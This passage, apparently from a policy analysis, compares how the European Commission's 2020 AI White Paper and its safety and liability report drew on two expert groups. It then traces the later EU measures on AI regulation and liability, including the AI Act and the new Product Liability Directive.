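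The Commission concluded that the EU might need a new law specifically on AI. It suggested mandatory requirements for high-risk AI, "taking into account" the HLEG's guidelines. The requirements covered training data, record-keeping, information, robustness and accuracy, human oversight, and remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition in public places. Most are easy to connect to the HLEG's seven requirements, although the Commission did not match the two lists itself.

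| HLEG requirement | Closest proposal in the White Paper |
|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Depending on the use, a person approves a decision in advance, can review it afterwards, or can stop the system |
| Technical robustness and safety | Systems are accurate, cope with errors and resist attacks; training data cover dangerous situations |
| Privacy and data governance | Protection of personal data, largely through existing law; records of the training data |
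| Transparency | Information about a system's purpose, limits and expected accuracy; notice that people are dealing with AI |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Sufficiently representative training data |
| Societal and environmental well-being | No duty; a possible principle for the plan on AI that the Commission coordinates with member states |
| Accountability | Documentation of how developers built and tested the system; checks before it goes on the market |

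The checks in the last row are *conformity assessments*, which EU law already requires for many products. They could include testing, inspection or certification, and an examination of the algorithms and training data. This went further than the HLEG, which had asked only that systems be auditable. The Commission did less on redress, the part of accountability closest to compensation. Companies would have no duty to set up the complaint mechanisms that the HLEG had recommended. The Commission said only that people harmed by AI should have effective redress in court, whether or not the system was high-risk, and left the details to the safety and liability report.

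An application would normally count as high-risk if it was used in a sector where significant risks were likely, such as healthcare or transport, and the particular use was also risky. A hospital's appointment software would not count because a fault in it would rarely cause serious harm. Recruitment software and remote biometric identification would count as high-risk in every sector. A biased recruitment system would therefore face the strictest rules on prevention, but a rejected applicant would still have no new claim for compensation.

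### What the White Paper says about liability

The White Paper names the HLEG repeatedly but never the liability group. On compensation, it cites the Commission's own safety and liability report instead. Some readers confused the two groups. The law firm Osborne Clarke, for example, called the liability group the "High Level Expert Group (HLEG) on Liability and New Technologies" in its *European Commission's AI White Paper*.

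The White Paper nevertheless described the problems much as the NTF had. People injured by AI might be unable to get the evidence they needed to sue, and it was unclear how far the Product Liability Directive applied to defects caused by weak cybersecurity.

The Commission wanted victims of AI to have the same level of protection as other victims, without holding back innovation. It said it would consider amending the Product Liability Directive and harmonising parts of national liability law, but it only asked for views on the burden of proof.

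The White Paper also kept the rules on prevention separate from liability. Each duty would fall on whoever could best deal with the risk, for example the developer while designing a system and the deployer while using it, "without prejudice" to who would be liable for damage.

The same separation affected record-keeping. The proposed records covered a system's training data, programming and testing, and companies would have to make them available mainly to public authorities. In the example of the delivery robot that knocks down a pedestrian, the records might show how the maker had trained the robot, but not what the robot detected just before the collision, and the pedestrian would have no right to see them. The NTF's proposals on logging dealt with both problems.

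### Three uses of the NTF's report

The Commission relied on the HLEG mainly in the safety half of its safety and liability report. The first footnote refers to the HLEG's definition of AI, which covers human-designed systems that pursue a complex goal by perceiving their environment, interpreting data and deciding what to do. The Commission also cited the HLEG's policy recommendations on whether people should control which decisions they delegate to machines. It cited the ethics guidelines when raising possible legal requirements for transparency, robustness, accountability, human oversight and unbiased outcomes.

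The half about liability refers to the NTF's report three times. One reference concerns the NTF's proposal to shift the burden of proof when a company breaks a safety rule. The Commission said national legislators could consider this, and mentioned only causation and fault, not the existence of a defect. It then asked whether, and how far, an EU measure should ease or reverse the burden of proof for damage caused by AI.

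On strict liability, the Commission followed the NTF in singling out technologies that could seriously harm the public, and added that some services, such as traffic management and power distribution, might carry similar risks. The NTF had called strict liability an appropriate response, but the Commission asked whether it might be needed and whether to combine it with compulsory insurance, as for cars. It did not say who should be liable, and warned that the choice could affect the development and uptake of AI.

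Lastly, the Commission mentioned the problem of a company that had not logged the relevant data or would not share them, but it did not mention the presumption that the NTF had proposed as a solution. It was still considering whether to adapt the burden of proof for the large majority of AI applications, which would remain outside strict liability.

The change in tone is clearest in the conclusion, where the Commission followed the NTF's executive summary almost word for word. Both wrote that new technologies may make it harder to compensate victims in every justified case, and that the resulting division of costs may be unfair or inefficient. The NTF then wrote that certain adjustments "need to be made", whereas the Commission wrote that they "could be considered".

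### What the Commission left out

Several of the NTF's findings did not survive even as questions.

| NTF finding | Treatment in the safety and liability report |
|---|---|
| Strict liability falls on the frontend or backend operator, whichever has more control | No mention of the two kinds of operator |
| Suppliers of linked components are jointly liable if nobody can tell which one failed | Describes the problem but proposes no solution |
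| Producers lose the development risk defence | Warns that producers may use the defence more often, but does not propose to abolish it |
| Producers are liable for defects that arise after sale while they control updates | Suggests revisiting the directive's focus on when a product enters the market |
| Compensation funds protect victims who cannot collect what they are owed | No mention |
| Destruction of data can count as damage | No mention |
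| AI systems do not need legal personality | No mention |

The omission of joint liability is the hardest to understand. The Commission itself observed that victims may find it very difficult to identify who is liable when many connected devices interact, and it could easily have tested the NTF's rule in a consultation. The Commission gave no reasons for its selection. Caution is a likely explanation, since it had told Parliament only weeks earlier that it had no position.

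The White Paper does not mention legal personality for AI. Both groups had opposed the idea, so the Commission could drop it without openly disagreeing with Parliament.

### Side by side, but not merged

In the package, the HLEG's work shaped the rules for preventing harm, and the NTF's work shaped the questions about compensating for it. The Commission cited both groups for the same point only once. In the last footnote of the safety and liability report, it cited the NTF's executive summary and the HLEG's recommendation 27.2 to support the claim that AI could make compensation harder to obtain.

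The two documents sort AI by risk differently. The White Paper's high-risk category depends on the sector and the use, and it includes threats to fundamental rights, while the category for possible strict liability depends mainly on physical danger to the public. Diagnostic software in a hospital could therefore be high-risk under the White Paper but remain under fault liability. Separate categories may be justified, but neither document explains how they relate.

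The NTF's finding on safety rules could have connected the two groups' work. The finding covered only binding law, but once the HLEG's requirements became legal duties, a company that broke them might have had to prove that it had not caused the harm. The Commission discussed the duties and the burden of proof in separate documents and did not spell out this link.

The European Commission has since described the HLEG's work as "central" to developing its approach to AI. That is fair for the White Paper's proposals on regulation, but the package drew far more on the NTF's work for liability.

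### The consultation

The public could comment on the European Commission's *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) until 14 June 2020, almost four weeks longer than originally planned, according to its results page. The Commission received more than 1,250 contributions. In a preliminary evaluation summarised in Wahl's *Commission* (2020), 60.7% of respondents favoured revising the Product Liability Directive to cover risks from certain AI applications, and 47% wanted to adapt national liability rules for all AI applications.

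These respondents gave the Commission more support for updating an existing EU law than for intervening broadly in national ones. They chose to take part, so the figures do not measure public opinion. The 53% not counted in the second figure did not necessarily oppose all changes to national law, since some may have wanted changes only for certain applications or had no opinion.

### What followed

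Parliament returned to some of the firmer proposals that the Commission had left out. The European Parliament's *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020), a resolution of 20 October that cites both groups, called for a regulation to make operators of high-risk AI strictly liable and require them to have insurance. It adopted the distinction between frontend and backend operators, and the University of Vienna's *JURI recommendations on liability regime for AI adopt concept of ‘frontend operator’* (2020) traces the underlying concepts to the NTF member Christiane Wendehorst. Unlike the NTF, Parliament wanted all operators to be jointly liable, regardless of which had more control. It rejected a publicly funded EU compensation scheme but accepted special national funds in exceptional cases. It also dropped the idea of legal personality for AI.

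The Commission gave priority to prevention. It proposed the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, in April 2021, and the EU adopted it in 2024. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) points out that three recitals in the Act's preamble refer to the HLEG's guidelines. The Act's binding duties for high-risk systems include human oversight and automatic logging. In July 2026 an amendment postponed these duties to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already subject to certain EU safety laws, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

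In September 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have connected the two groups' work. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI, and in some cases presumed causation if a company had broken its duties under the AI Act. The proposal did not include strict liability. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement, and it did so later that year.

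The new Product Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed on the same day, became law in 2024. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to transpose it, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date. It includes much of what the NTF wanted from producers. It covers software, defects that arise while the manufacturer controls updates, and the loss of private data. Courts must presume a defect if the manufacturer withholds evidence or has broken a relevant safety rule, but the manufacturer can rebut the presumption. The development risk defence remains, though member states can make limited exceptions. The directive does not create strict liability for operators, so a pedestrian suing the retailer that sent out the delivery robot still depends on national law.

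In his 2025 study for Parliament, Bertolini argued that the EU had reversed its priorities, starting with liability and ending with prior compliance. The Commission's later actions support him. It proposed the AI Act 17 months before the two liability directives, and in a planning document it described its liability initiative as a complement to the Act (European Commission, 2021).

The 2018 documents fit Bertolini's argument less well. Parliament had started with liability in 2017, but the Commission called for members of both expert groups on the same day. Its April 2018 strategy set an earlier deadline for the ethics guidelines than for the report on liability and safety. The Commission thus never put liability first. Bertolini is right, though, that binding rules on prior compliance gained importance later, since the HLEG's guidelines were voluntary. Because the AI Act's high-risk duties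 were postponed, the new product liability rules will now apply first, almost a year before any of those duties.
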